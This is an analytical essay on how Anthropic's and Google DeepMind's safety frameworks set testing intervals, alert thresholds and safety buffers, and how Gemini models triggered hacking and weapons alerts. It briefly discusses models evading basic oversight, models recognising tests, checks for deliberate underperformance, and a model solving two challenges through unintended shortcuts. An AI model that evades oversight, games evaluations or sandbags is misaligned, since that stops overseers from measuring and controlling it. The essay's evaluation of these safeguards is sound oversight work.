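The reports come at fixed intervals but aren't a direct substitute for the old testing schedule. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, lets a report describe the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. A model that Anthropic starts using internally the day after that date might not appear in a report for about seven months.

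At the average growth rate of 2018 to 2024, seven months of growth came to a factor of about eight, already more than a sixfold buffer would cover. Doubling the rate of progress would square that factor, to about 64. Anthropic uses the same arithmetic when it calculates that a ninefold yearly increase becomes 81-fold if the rate doubles.

When Anthropic determines that an internal model could pose risks from sabotage or automated research well beyond those of any model it has publicly analysed, it must act faster and publish an analysis within 30 days. But the policy sets no deadline for making that determination.

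### Rewriting the research threshold

Version 3.0 set the AI research threshold at the ability to compress two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. It removed the lower AI R&D-4 threshold, which Anthropic had been struggling to show its models had not reached.

Anthropic then revised the new threshold twice in five months. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The company also crosses the threshold through a dramatic acceleration, meaning that it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate they would have without significant help from AI, and that automation plausibly accounts for much of the difference.

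In version 3.4, the rate must also be twice the fastest that Anthropic had sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed significantly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that models would improve by 6 points a year without AI's help and 12 with it, and that the fastest earlier sustained rate was also 12. The threshold is met under version 3.1 because AI has doubled the rate, but under version 3.4 the rate would have to reach 24.

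Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their own successors. If AI's help only offsets a slowdown from other causes, progress may well stay steady. This reasoning is fair for a threshold about runaway acceleration, but it addresses concerns about oversight less well, because AI is responsible for half of the progress in the example, and the old threshold for entry-level research might have caught that.

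The weapons threshold changed too. Version 3.0 covered models that could significantly help expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since version 3.3, in May 2026, the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19, but the model must be able to stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. Because the new threshold requires less harm but more ability, a given model could be closer to it or further from it than before.

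### Crossing a threshold on a forecast

The phrase "observes or expects" became important in November 2026, after METR had spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, with access to internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported METR's estimate that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The threshold of 2 lies inside that interval, so the measurement alone could not show whether Anthropic had crossed it.

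The estimate depended on models that Anthropic had not released, so a trigger tied to public releases would have gone off late. Three of these models, which METR called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, had finished training between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi noted that someone looking only at public models could argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump. Anthropic's estimates in its system cards had also risen, from at least 1.5 for Opus 5.5 in September to about 1.7 for a later Haiku model.

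In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's "early warning threshold". Both can be true if models reach the threshold before they become dangerous. In that case, the threshold works like an evaluation trigger, followed by a buffer that nobody has measured. Outsiders can't fully check how much of the buffer remains because Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, although METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so.

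In a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It also admitted that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration immediately, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relayed a TechCrunch report. Within days, on November 10, Anthropic filed an amendment saying that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's explanation that it relied on expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

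In a system card dated November 9, Anthropic had written that it didn't consider Claude Mythos 5.2, the latest model it had released, to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

This is a change from 2023, when forecasts didn't oblige Anthropic to act. Acting on an expected crossing gains time, as a buffer does, but how much depends on when the company is willing to make the forecast. Anthropic announced this one only after outside investigators had published an estimate close to the limit.

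The consequences are less clear than they would have been under a fixed rule. Version 3.4 requires an outside review when a report covers a highly capable model and omits important information. It defines a highly capable model as one that crosses the research threshold, so a determination based on future models doesn't by itself trigger the requirement. Anthropic's promise to delay if it is in the lead comes closer to applying because it includes models the company will imminently develop, but the promise still requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up.

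On November 30, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced delays that went beyond these requirements. The company paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of its next model's early training from November to January, which gave it six more weeks to reassign technical staff to safety work and build computing systems that better protect model weights. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Amodei described the six-week postponement as proactive rather than a response to a particular safety or security risk, and acknowledged "costly delays" to both internal and commercial launches. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones. This gives testers a fixed period in which the model can't speed up work on its successor, without requiring anyone to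 estimate how far the model is from a threshold.

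## Google DeepMind's early warning tests and alert thresholds

Google DeepMind, the Google laboratory behind the Gemini models, published its first safety framework on May 17, 2024, eight months after Anthropic's. It also started with a sixfold figure, but dropped it in less than nine months. It still promises a "safety buffer" and now uses an evaluation trigger called an alert threshold, which is meant to go off before a model reaches a dangerous level.

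The framework has had four versions, and the newest, version 3.1, dates from April 17, 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, reported on September 23 that Google DeepMind had listed no later version, and none appears to have followed.

### Equal buffer and interval

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels, or CCLs. The first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* had seven, including the ability to significantly help a non-expert develop known biological threats. The company aimed to run "early warning evaluations" on its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. If a model passed a set of these evaluations, the company would write a response plan.

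A footnote gave the size of the buffer. Google DeepMind had to be confident that a model would pass the tests before it came within a factor of six in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a CCL. With *B* = 6 and *k* = 6, the condition *B* ≥ *k·t·e* becomes

**t·e ≤ 1**

This leaves no room for growth during testing, abilities the tests miss, or later enhancements. If the CCL is at 100 units of effective compute, the evaluation trigger is at 16.7. A model at 16.6 doesn't reach the trigger, and its next compute-based test comes at 99.6. If training adds just 1% while the tests run, the model crosses the CCL. With Anthropic's fourfold interval, the same model would have been tested at 66.4.

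The three-month rule had the same problem, because a model slightly more than three months of fine-tuning away from a CCL could reach it during the next tests. The two kinds of progress can also combine, since a model might grow 5.9-fold and receive almost three months of fine-tuning without reaching either limit. If enhancements add a factor of 3 a year, as Anthropic estimated in 2024, the combined gain would be about 7.7-fold, well beyond the buffer.

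Other parts of the first version made it safer than this worst case. To be confident of a sixfold distance, testers who could be wrong by a factor of two about how far a model is from a CCL would have to set the trigger about twelvefold below it. Google DeepMind also counted abilities that a model could gain from reasonably foreseeable fine-tuning and agent software as abilities it already had, so *e* had to cover only what testers missed or couldn't foresee. As with Anthropic's policy, the three-month tests left a single large training run as the main danger.

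Google DeepMind said that a sixfold rise in training computation corresponds only roughly to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. Training computation is roughly proportional to a model's size multiplied by the amount of text it learns from. If both grow equally, a sixfold rise multiplies each by √6, or about 2.45, which is near the top of Google DeepMind's range. On the same assumption, a model three times as large takes nine times the computation, so it could pass the whole buffer unless the company tested it partway through training.

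Google DeepMind said it would pause further deployment or development, or "implement additional protocols" such as more precise tests, if a model passed the early warning tests before safeguards were ready. The second option meant that passing the tests didn't necessarily lead to a pause.

### No numbers after February 2025

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published on February 4, dropped the sixfold and three-month figures. The company now intended to test its most powerful models "regularly", along with any that might show an exceptional jump in ability. It introduced the alert threshold, a level on the early warning tests that signals that a model may reach a CCL before the next round of tests. The company said it might test more often or adjust the threshold if rapid progress made its "safety buffer" inadequate.

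The buffer's stated purpose hadn't changed, but outsiders could no longer check whether the buffer was large enough, because the condition *B* ≥ *k·t·e* requires a value for the interval and "regularly" doesn't specify one.

Google DeepMind doesn't appear to have published a reason for dropping the numbers, though it did explain other changes. In footnotes, it gave reasons for removing autonomy as a separate risk category and for replacing fixed levels of deployment safeguards with a single process. Its announcement, Google DeepMind (2025), also justified the new process on the grounds that every critical capability deserved thorough treatment.

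The reason may have been the one Anthropic gave in October 2024, that nobody could confidently predict how large a buffer a model needed. Google DeepMind's footnote required the same kind of prediction. But this is a guess, and it wouldn't explain why Google DeepMind also dropped its testing interval, since Anthropic kept its own.

Google DeepMind may never have applied the numbers to a full round of tests. In May 2024, it aimed to have the framework in place by early 2025, but it removed the numbers in early 2025.

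Version 2.0 filled some gaps that the company had acknowledged in 2024. The first version described five levels of security and four of deployment safeguards but didn't assign them to CCLs. Version 2.0 recommended a security level for each misuse CCL, using RAND's scale. This matters for the buffer because a company can't estimate how long safeguards will take to build until it knows which ones it will need.

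| Version | When a test or assessment is due | What can raise the alarm | Size of the buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | Every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress | Passing a set of early warning tests | At least sixfold, or three months of fine-tuning |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | "Regularly", and for models that might show an exceptional jump | Early warning test results | Not given |
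| 3.0 (September 2025) | At the first external release, and for later versions with material gains | Test results or, for AI research, evidence of the company's own progress | Not given |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Before the first external release, and for later versions whose gains could undermine the case for accepting the risk | Test results, expert assessments and other information | The alert threshold is "marginally earlier" than the CCL |

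### Assessments tied to releases

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on September 22, 2025, made the schedule more definite by linking it to releases. The company carries out a risk assessment for the first external deployment of each new frontier model. It assesses later versions of that model if they have meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, until it retires the model or deploys a more capable one.

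The interval *k* is therefore as large as the jump from one assessed model to the next. In a hypothetical example, the CCL is at 100 units of effective compute, the alert threshold is at 20, and the last assessed model was at 15. If the company trains its next model with eight times as much effective compute, that model will be at 120, and the company will learn from the assessment before release that it has crossed both the alert threshold and the CCL.

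Customers would still be protected, because Google DeepMind must approve the safeguards before it releases a model that has reached a CCL. A test before release can therefore serve much of a buffer's purpose when the danger comes from customers. It protects less against dangers from the company's own use of the model, and less against theft, since the weights exist before the release and may not have the recommended protection. Google DeepMind says it tests models during development as appropriate, but neither version 3.0 nor version 3.1 sets a maximum amount of growth before it must test them.

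Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, narrows the rule for when updated models need a full assessment. They now need one only if their abilities are materially better and the company believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. To check this, the company compares models after further rounds of training, using their size, origin and general test scores. It may also run lighter versions of the early warning tests.

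The second condition makes some sense. If the CCL is at 100, a rise from 5 to 10 may not matter, whereas a rise from 80 to 95 probably does, even though it is proportionally much smaller. A fixed interval gives more weight to the first rise. But the new rule works only if Google DeepMind knows roughly how close the model is to the CCL, and a model near the CCL could look far from it if testing doesn't elicit its full capabilities.

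Version 3.1 also clarifies that each new version of a model is compared with the last one that had a full assessment. Five small updates therefore count together, so a model can't pass a CCL unnoticed because each update adds only a little capability. This partly answers the worry about gradual change that critics raised over Anthropic's 2026 policy.

The company may skip the full pre-release assessment only for a low-risk external deployment, such as access for a few trusted testers. Its governance body must first decide that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a CCL.

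### What can count as an alert

In the first version of Google DeepMind's framework, a model triggered an alert by passing tests. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind wrote that it could base the alert threshold on information about how much its own research was speeding up, instead of on evaluation scores, but only for AI research risks.

Google DeepMind reasoned that, for most dangers, tests have to be conservative because outsiders may work harder to draw out a model's abilities than the company's testers do. AI research is different because the company doesn't expect anyone else to put significantly more effort into it than it does. If its own researchers have tried to get as much help as possible from a model, their results are good evidence of what the model can do, and the part of *e* in the buffer condition that comes from missed ability should be small.

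This is a reasonable argument about present abilities, and it avoids relying on artificial research tasks. It is a weaker argument about the near future, because researchers may use a model for months before someone finds a much better way to organise its work, and the speed-up will appear only after that.

The delay matters more because of how the company has rewritten the CCL. In 2024, a model reached the lower research CCL if it could significantly accelerate research at a leading laboratory, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. Version 2.0 covered models that could accelerate AI development or already had, and gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example. Since version 3.0, the CCL has applied to a model that "has been used" to accelerate development and has caused a substantial acceleration, but the company gives no figure for "substantial". A model can therefore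 cross this CCL only after the acceleration has happened. Any advance warning must come from the alert threshold, which the company might set at a smaller acceleration, though it hasn't said how much smaller.

In version 3.1, Google DeepMind extended the broader approach to every CCL, so an alert threshold may now draw on test results, expert assessments and other information. The advantage is that a model with a mediocre score can still trigger an alert if biologists find its advice worryingly good. But experts may also explain away a high score, and without a published rule for combining the evidence, outsiders can't tell whether a given result should have counted as an alert.

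The new glossary defines alert thresholds as "marginally earlier than our CCLs" but also says they are meant to account for a model reaching a CCL before the next assessment. These aims conflict unless assessments are very frequent. At the twelvefold yearly growth assumed earlier, effective compute rises about 3.5-fold in six months. If assessments are six months apart and a model reaches the CCL at 100 units of effective compute, the alert threshold can be no higher than 29 units, even without allowing for testing time or enhancements. A threshold of 80 units fits "marginally" better but would give about one month's warning.

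"Marginally" is the only indication of the buffer's size that Google DeepMind has given since it dropped the sixfold figure. It suggests a much smaller buffer, though it may just be loose wording.

### Moving the threshold in either direction

Since version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind has said that it may adjust its alert thresholds or test more often if progress becomes too fast for the buffer to remain adequate. This is better in principle than a fixed number of months, because the buffer can grow as progress speeds up. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, a six-month buffer has to cover about a 3.5-fold increase. If growth rises to thirtyfold a year, it has to cover about a 5.5-fold increase. But the company says only that it may make these changes, and it hasn't specified a rate of progress that would require them.

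Google DeepMind can also move the alert threshold closer to the CCL after a model reaches it. The 2024 version allowed more precise tests once a model had reached the threshold, and versions 2.0 and 3.0 allowed additional assessments for a model that remained "quite distant" from a CCL. Version 3.1 made moving the threshold an explicit option. If Google DeepMind judges that a flagged model is still distant from the CCL and that the risks remain acceptable, its response may include "updating the alert threshold to ensure the safety buffer remains appropriate".

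To justify raising an alert threshold, the company needs evidence that the distance between the threshold and the CCL is larger than it intended. For example, a set of hacking tasks might turn out to be much easier than the attacks they represent. Finding that a flagged model is below the CCL is not enough, because an alert threshold is supposed to flag models before they reach the CCL. If alert thresholds are only marginally below CCLs, a flagged model that is still far from the CCL means that something was wrong with the test or with the way the company set the threshold.

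Raising the threshold for a weaker reason would shrink the buffer. Suppose the CCL is at 100 units of effective compute, the alert threshold is at 25, and a model at 30 triggers the alert. The company raises the threshold to 50 because the model seems harmless. An updated version at 45 would not trigger the alert, even though a model with a little more than twice its effective compute would cross the CCL.

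Anthropic's similar 2023 rule required it to amend its policy before resuming training. Google DeepMind can move an alert threshold without publishing a new framework, because the framework doesn't contain the thresholds.

The company has also stopped mentioning pauses as a response to an alert. Version 2.0 said a response plan might put deployment or development on hold if the available safeguards weren't sufficient. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 omit that sentence, although both still require safeguards before the company releases a model that has reached a CCL.

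### Tracked Capability Levels

Version 3.1 introduced two Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) for models that could cause "significant but not severe" harm. One covers CBRN weapons, and the other covers a model's ability to evade human control. The company didn't define any for hacking or manipulation. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) included separate TCL and CCL assessments for weapons and for loss of control.

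The weapons TCL can serve as an earlier safety margin. Like the weapons CCL, it concerns people with low to medium resources, but it covers smaller attacks. A model that could help them cause severe harm would almost certainly have reached the TCL first. Once a model reaches the TCL, Google DeepMind must develop safeguards, test them and approve the remaining risk before a general release. The company would then already have working filters and monitoring when a later model approached the CCL, so it would need less time to prepare.

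The TCL is less useful for protecting the weights, because Google DeepMind recommends no particular security level for it. For the weapons CCL, the company recommends Security Level 2+, which is RAND's second level plus protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. A model that has reached only the TCL also doesn't need a safety case, which is a structured argument that the company has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level.

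The company chose each TCL according to how much harm a model could cause, not how fast models improve, so a TCL isn't a safety buffer in the usual sense. The gap between a TCL and a CCL might represent anywhere from two months to two years of progress. The company sets alert thresholds only for CCLs, so a TCL has no buffer of its own. A large enough training run could carry a model past both levels between assessments. The framework also doesn't specify where significant harm ends and severe harm begins.

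The other TCL, Stealth and Situational Awareness, is mostly a new name for Instrumental Reasoning Level 1, a CCL that versions 2.0 and 3.0 defined in nearly the same words. It applies when a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

The change strengthened the company's commitment in one respect. In version 3.0, the old level was only illustrative and had no rules for accepting the risk. Under version 3.1, a model that reaches the TCL requires periodic risk assessments, which also cover high-risk uses inside Google. But the company also removed a second, higher level for models that could undermine human control even while someone monitored their reasoning.

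This TCL is defined somewhat cautiously. A model reaches it when the company *cannot rule out* a serious loss of control, so uncertainty alone is enough to require an assessment. This is more like the burden of proof that Anthropic adopted in 2024 than a numerical buffer.

### Who checks the company's judgement

frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considered the new version an improvement overall, particularly because of the TCLs and the higher security standard. But the review called the new section on governance thin and objected that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

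The section is one short paragraph and doesn't name a committee. Version 2.0 required bodies such as Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council to review and approve the response plan when a model reached an alert threshold. Later versions don't include that requirement, although an unnamed "governance function" must still approve safeguards before release.

thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, saw the same move towards overall judgement at other leading companies. He thought it could work in a company with a strong safety culture that follows the spirit of its rules, and would fail completely in one that only wanted to appear safe. He found the decisions so far reasonable, but complained that no company was willing to commit to anything.

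Google DeepMind may also alert outsiders later than it once considered. In 2024, it was exploring whether to alert outside bodies when a model met the thresholds in its early warning tests. Since version 2.0, it has aimed to inform governments only when a model has reached a CCL and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. An alert threshold can therefore give the company time to prepare while governments receive no early warning.

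## What happened when Gemini models crossed alert thresholds

Google has reported alerts for two dangers, hacking and CBRN weapons. The first alert came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, launched in late March 2025, which reached the threshold for hacking. Google eventually judged that this model and the next three in the table hadn't reached the CCL for either danger. In October 2026, it could no longer rule out that Gemini 4 Argon was approaching both CCLs.

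| Model | Date | Hacking | CBRN weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Launched late March 2025 | Alert, CCL not reached | No alert |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 1, 2025 | Alert, CCL not reached | Alert; Google at first couldn't rule out the CCL, then did |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Alert, CCL not reached | No alert, under a revised standard |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Alert, CCL not reached | Safeguards kept in place |
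| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | Google can't rule out that it is approaching the CCL | The same, for biological information |

### From six hard challenges to eleven

A model reaches Google's hacking CCL, Cyber Uplift Level 1, if it helps enough with high-impact cyberattacks to cause severe additional expected harm. Google tests for this with 50 challenges developed with an outside partner, and it classes 12 of them as hard. Each hard challenge covers one difficult part of an attack, such as writing code to exploit a known vulnerability. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of the 12 and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11.

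Some of that improvement may come from better elicitation. Google gave Gemini 3 Pro more steps per attempt and extra tools, including web search, and acknowledged that the results aren't strictly comparable. It chose to measure the newest model as accurately as possible, because older models are further from the CCLs. That is the right priority for a safety buffer, though it makes the rate of progress harder to measure.

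Google didn't state in the text of the report how many challenges a model must solve to trigger the alert. If the pass mark were a fixed number of these 12 challenges, it would be six or lower, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached the threshold. But Google also wrote that Gemini 3 Pro crossed the threshold because it solved almost all of the hard challenges, which suggests a higher mark. Outsiders can't tell whether the threshold changed with the September 2025 framework or the earlier alert relied partly on other hacking tests, which Google has since retired because they added little information.

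### Gemini 3 Pro, from score to release

Google started by studying more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years. It divided each attack into seven phases and asked one or two experts per case to estimate what each phase cost and how much of it AI could foreseeably automate. The challenges test four skills that such attacks require: researching a target, building tools, using them, and staying hidden.

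Gemini 3 Pro had 75 attempts at each challenge and needed only one success, which makes the test very sensitive. If attempts are independent, a model with a 1% chance of success on each one has a 53% chance of solving the challenge. Gemini 3 Pro found an unintended shortcut on two of the 11 challenges it solved. Google's experts read the transcripts, concluded that the model could probably have solved both challenges properly, and counted them. Without them, it would have scored nine, still well above the Gemini 2.5 models.

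The alert led Google to test the model on 13 harder challenges, which simulate whole attacks. Google had expected the original 12 to become inadequate and had already worked on the new ones with the same partner. In one of Google's examples, the attacker has to investigate a system, exploit a vulnerability, map the network and then exploit a second vulnerability. Gemini 3 Pro didn't complete any of the 13. Google's security experts reviewed the results, which were still preliminary for the new challenges, and the company concluded that the model was below the CCL. It then approved the release through its internal process.

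Google DeepMind kept safeguards in place as a precaution, including request filters and training to make the model refuse concrete help with an attack. The model may still analyse publicly known vulnerabilities, explain defensive programming and give general information that is easy to find online.

| Step | What Google published | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating attack costs | The method and the types of attack | The reasoning, but not the estimates behind this decision |
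| Scoring the model | 11 of 12, with the number of attempts and the tools | Whether the account is consistent, but not the score |
| Raising the alert | That the model met the threshold | Not how far above the threshold it was |
| Following up | None of 13 solved | Not how far the model got in each attack |
| Judging the CCL | The experts' conclusion | Whether the conclusion fits the published scores |
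| Adding safeguards | A general description | Whether they withstand attempts to get around them in the public model |

Google used outside testers, who found that Gemini 3 Pro was faster than people at some well-defined tasks but had more trouble with hard ones. Google's security team considered this consistent with its own results. But Google didn't name the testers and only summarised their findings. The AI Agent Index, an outside survey of AI agents, had noted that Google also didn't identify the external testers it mentioned for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

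### Little information at eleven and at zero

A test is saturated when models score too close to the maximum for it to measure much further improvement. Google's original test was nearly saturated, with 11 of 12 challenges solved. The new test had the opposite problem, because a model that scores zero could be just short of its first success or years away from it.

The difference matters because scores on a multi-stage test can rise quickly from very low to very high. Suppose each new challenge has four independent stages and a model gets the same 75 attempts. A model that succeeds at each stage 20% of the time completes the whole attack on 0.16% of its attempts.

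| Success rate at each stage | Chance of completing a challenge at least once in 75 attempts | Expected score out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 1.5 |
| 30% | 46% | 5.9 |
| 40% | 86% | 11.1 |
| 50% | 99% | 12.9 |

In this example, a model with a 20% success rate at each stage would have about a one-in-five chance of solving none of the 13 challenges. At a 40% rate, it would solve about 11 on average. A developer that looked only at completed attacks might therefore see no progress with one model and a score near the maximum with the next. Google could give a better measure of the remaining distance by publishing how many stages each model completed, and how often.

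The new challenges also don't quite match the definition of the CCL, which concerns how much a model helps attackers. A model can help a great deal without being able to carry out an attack alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack costs $1 million, half of it for building tools. A model that cuts that half by 80% reduces the total to $600,000, even if people still have to do everything else.

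Google's method is meant to estimate such savings, but the company gave no figure for them with its conclusion. The original challenges, which test individual skills, may be better evidence of how much a model helps a human attacker, and Gemini 3 Pro had solved nearly all of the hard ones. Google's conclusion may still be right, especially since the outside testers also found limits on hard tasks. But Google's published results are stronger evidence that the model couldn't complete a realistic attack alone than that it gave attackers too little help to matter.

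### Deep Think's alert for CBRN weapons

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, dated August 1, 2025, covers a version of Gemini that spends longer reasoning. The technology news site The Decoder reported that "exceptional differences" from earlier models prompted a full safety review, which found that Deep Think might have reached the alert threshold for CBRN Uplift Level 1, the weapons CCL.

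Google later disclosed that it initially couldn't rule out that Deep Think had reached the CCL itself. The buffer gave no usable warning in this case because the same model triggered the alert and possibly reached the CCL. Anthropic had been in a similar position with Claude Opus 4 that May. After further analysis, Google concluded that Deep Think was below the CCL, but in its November report it didn't describe the evidence for this conclusion or say how long the analysis took.

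Three months after Deep Think's release, Gemini 3 Pro didn't reach the CBRN alert threshold, even though it did significantly better than Deep Think on some questions about laboratory work, including planning how to clone DNA. Its score on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments didn't change significantly. The standard had changed, however, and Google explained that its revised framework assessed the additional harm a model was likely to cause in the real world, while the old approach had focused mainly on capabilities.

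This change makes sense because multiple-choice questions measure knowledge that an attacker needs but that isn't enough to make a weapon. Google also had experts try to get help from Gemini 3 Pro with each stage of an attack, and compared its answers with what the experts could find online. The model mostly saved them time, and its answers on biological, chemical and radiological weapons lacked the detail and correct sequences of steps that an attacker would need. Its nuclear answers were generally accurate and usable but contained little that was new. Outside testers rated its potential for misuse in the radiological and nuclear domains as "moderate", the second-lowest of four levels, and judged the answers too incomplete to provide significant help.

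Google also considered early results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices did physical laboratory work with either AI models or only the internet. Laboratory work is closer to the real danger than a question set, but the Google model in the trial was Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the trial couldn't measure how much more Deep Think or Gemini 3 Pro might help.

The new standard may be better, but Google adopted it after an alert, and the alert went away without a matching fall in capability. The practical effect was limited because Google kept its CBRN safeguards for Gemini 3 Pro. But a model now has to be more dangerous, or at least look more dangerous to Google's experts, before it triggers the same alert. Google could have shown how much the buffer had changed by judging Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro under both standards and publishing all four results.

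### Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon

The model card for the next version, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, is dated February 2026. According to ConductAtlas' summary, *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, the model was better at hacking than its predecessor and had reached the alert threshold, but not the CCL. Google had done extra hacking tests because Gemini 3 Pro had already reached the alert threshold. This is a sensible use of an alert, since it directs testing towards the danger where a small improvement is most likely to matter.

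In July 2026, Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said in Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* that Google hadn't reached a critical capability level and wouldn't launch a model that reached one without appropriate safeguards.

The assessment of Gemini 4 Argon three months later was less reassuring. According to the summary that thezvi quotes, Google couldn't rule out "the unmitigated model approaching" the CCLs for hacking and for biological information. "Unmitigated" means without Google's safeguards.

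This wording is hard to interpret. Gemini 3 Pro had definitely met the alert threshold for hacking, a sign that the CCL may be near. Taken literally, "cannot rule out … approaching" is a weaker conclusion, although Argon is a much stronger model. For biology, the statement clearly indicates greater capability than before, since Gemini 3 Pro had been below the alert threshold. In November 2025, Google had defined a clearer category for doubtful cases, "cannot rule out being at the CCL", but didn't use it in the Argon summary. thezvi took the summary to mean that Argon had potentially crossed important thresholds, and called Google's table of thresholds "very sloppy and confusing".

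Google also couldn't rule out that Argon was approaching the Tracked Capability Level for stealth and situational awareness. Eleven months earlier, Gemini 3 Pro had solved only 1 of 4 stealth challenges and 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges, and it often scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anyone extrapolating from those two models would have expected little or no progress.

For AI research, Gemini 3 Pro had been substantially below the alert threshold on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks that take people several hours. With Argon, Google also looked at its own work and found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of the process with people still involved.

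### What Google did before releasing Argon

Google announced Argon on September 30 and gave it first to selected cyber defenders, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026). These defenders and Google's internal teams were to get a version without hacking restrictions. Before a wider release, Google strengthened its safeguards against hacking and CBRN misuse, had internal and external testers attack them, and used monitors that could stop the model while it was working.

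About two weeks later, Google made Argon available to paying subscribers and developers worldwide. On October 13, Dragan and Popa (2026) described the approach to Argon's safety in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. The Italian news site Punto Informatico described three layers of protection against jailbreaks: one analyses each request in context, another looks for dangerous requests that appear harmless, and a third follows the model's reasoning and can end the conversation.

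A staged release is a short safety buffer in time. During those two weeks, Google could correct its safeguards while relatively few people had access. But a staged release doesn't protect against theft, and it depends on choosing the first users well, because some of them get the model with fewer restrictions than anyone else.

Google took the same approach with Argon's successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, at the end of October. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (2026) reports that Carbon, tested without guardrails, scored 88.2% on a test of finding vulnerabilities in real software and 54.8% on a test of determining whether attackers could exploit them. These scores show that Carbon is capable, but they don't measure how far it is from the hacking CCL.

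### How much warning the alerts gave

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro 11 months before it published the model card reporting that Gemini 3.1 Pro was still below the hacking CCL, and about 18 months before the Argon report. If effective compute grew twelvefold a year, as assumed earlier, it would have risen almost tenfold in the first 11 months. The buffer for hacking would then have been larger than the sixfold buffer Google DeepMind promised in 2024.

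This comparison has a weakness because the CCL changed when Google revised its standard in September 2025. A model's distance from the CCL may therefore have grown partly because of the new method. A model may also have crossed the CCL without Google recognising it. The published scores don't rule out either possibility.

For CBRN weapons, Google's first assessment of Deep Think implied that the alert had given no warning time. If Google's later analysis was correct, there were at least 14 months between the alert and any crossing of the capability threshold.

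Google used the warning on hacking well. It had harder challenges ready when the old ones were nearly saturated, and safeguards already in place for Gemini 3 Pro, so it didn't need to pause. The alerts were less useful as predictions, because Google later assessed Deep Think, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro without finding that any had reached the CCL.

A cautious trigger will produce some false alarms, but the alert for hacking stayed on after it was first triggered. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro received the same classification, although Gemini 2.5 Pro solved half of the hard challenges and Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly all of them. A second alert threshold between the first one and the Critical Capability Level (CCL) would have distinguished the two models.

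Low scores may also become less reliable as models get better at recognising tests. Gemini 3 Pro sometimes identified its environment as artificial in its reasoning. Google looked for deliberate underperformance and didn't find any. Argon recognised tests much more often, according to thezvi, who found evidence both for and against an effect on the results.

### Disputes over late and unclear reporting

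The public learned about some of these results well after it could use the models. Fortune (2025) reported on April 9 that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a key safety report. Critics said this broke commitments the company had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024.

A week later, Google explained in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that it would publish one detailed technical report for each model family, after general release. It also promised separate, regular reports on dangerous capabilities, with one "coming soon". By May 9, Google had replaced that promise in the card's opening note with a statement that it might update model cards to include new evaluations. An updated card can contain the same results as a separate report, but readers don't know when to expect one.

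Google's schedule makes more sense for a small trial than for a preview that is already widely available, because people can misuse a preview as easily as a final version. By July, Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) confirmed that the model had reached no CCL. That finding supports Google's decision to release the model, but it doesn't address the complaint that outsiders had to wait for the evidence.

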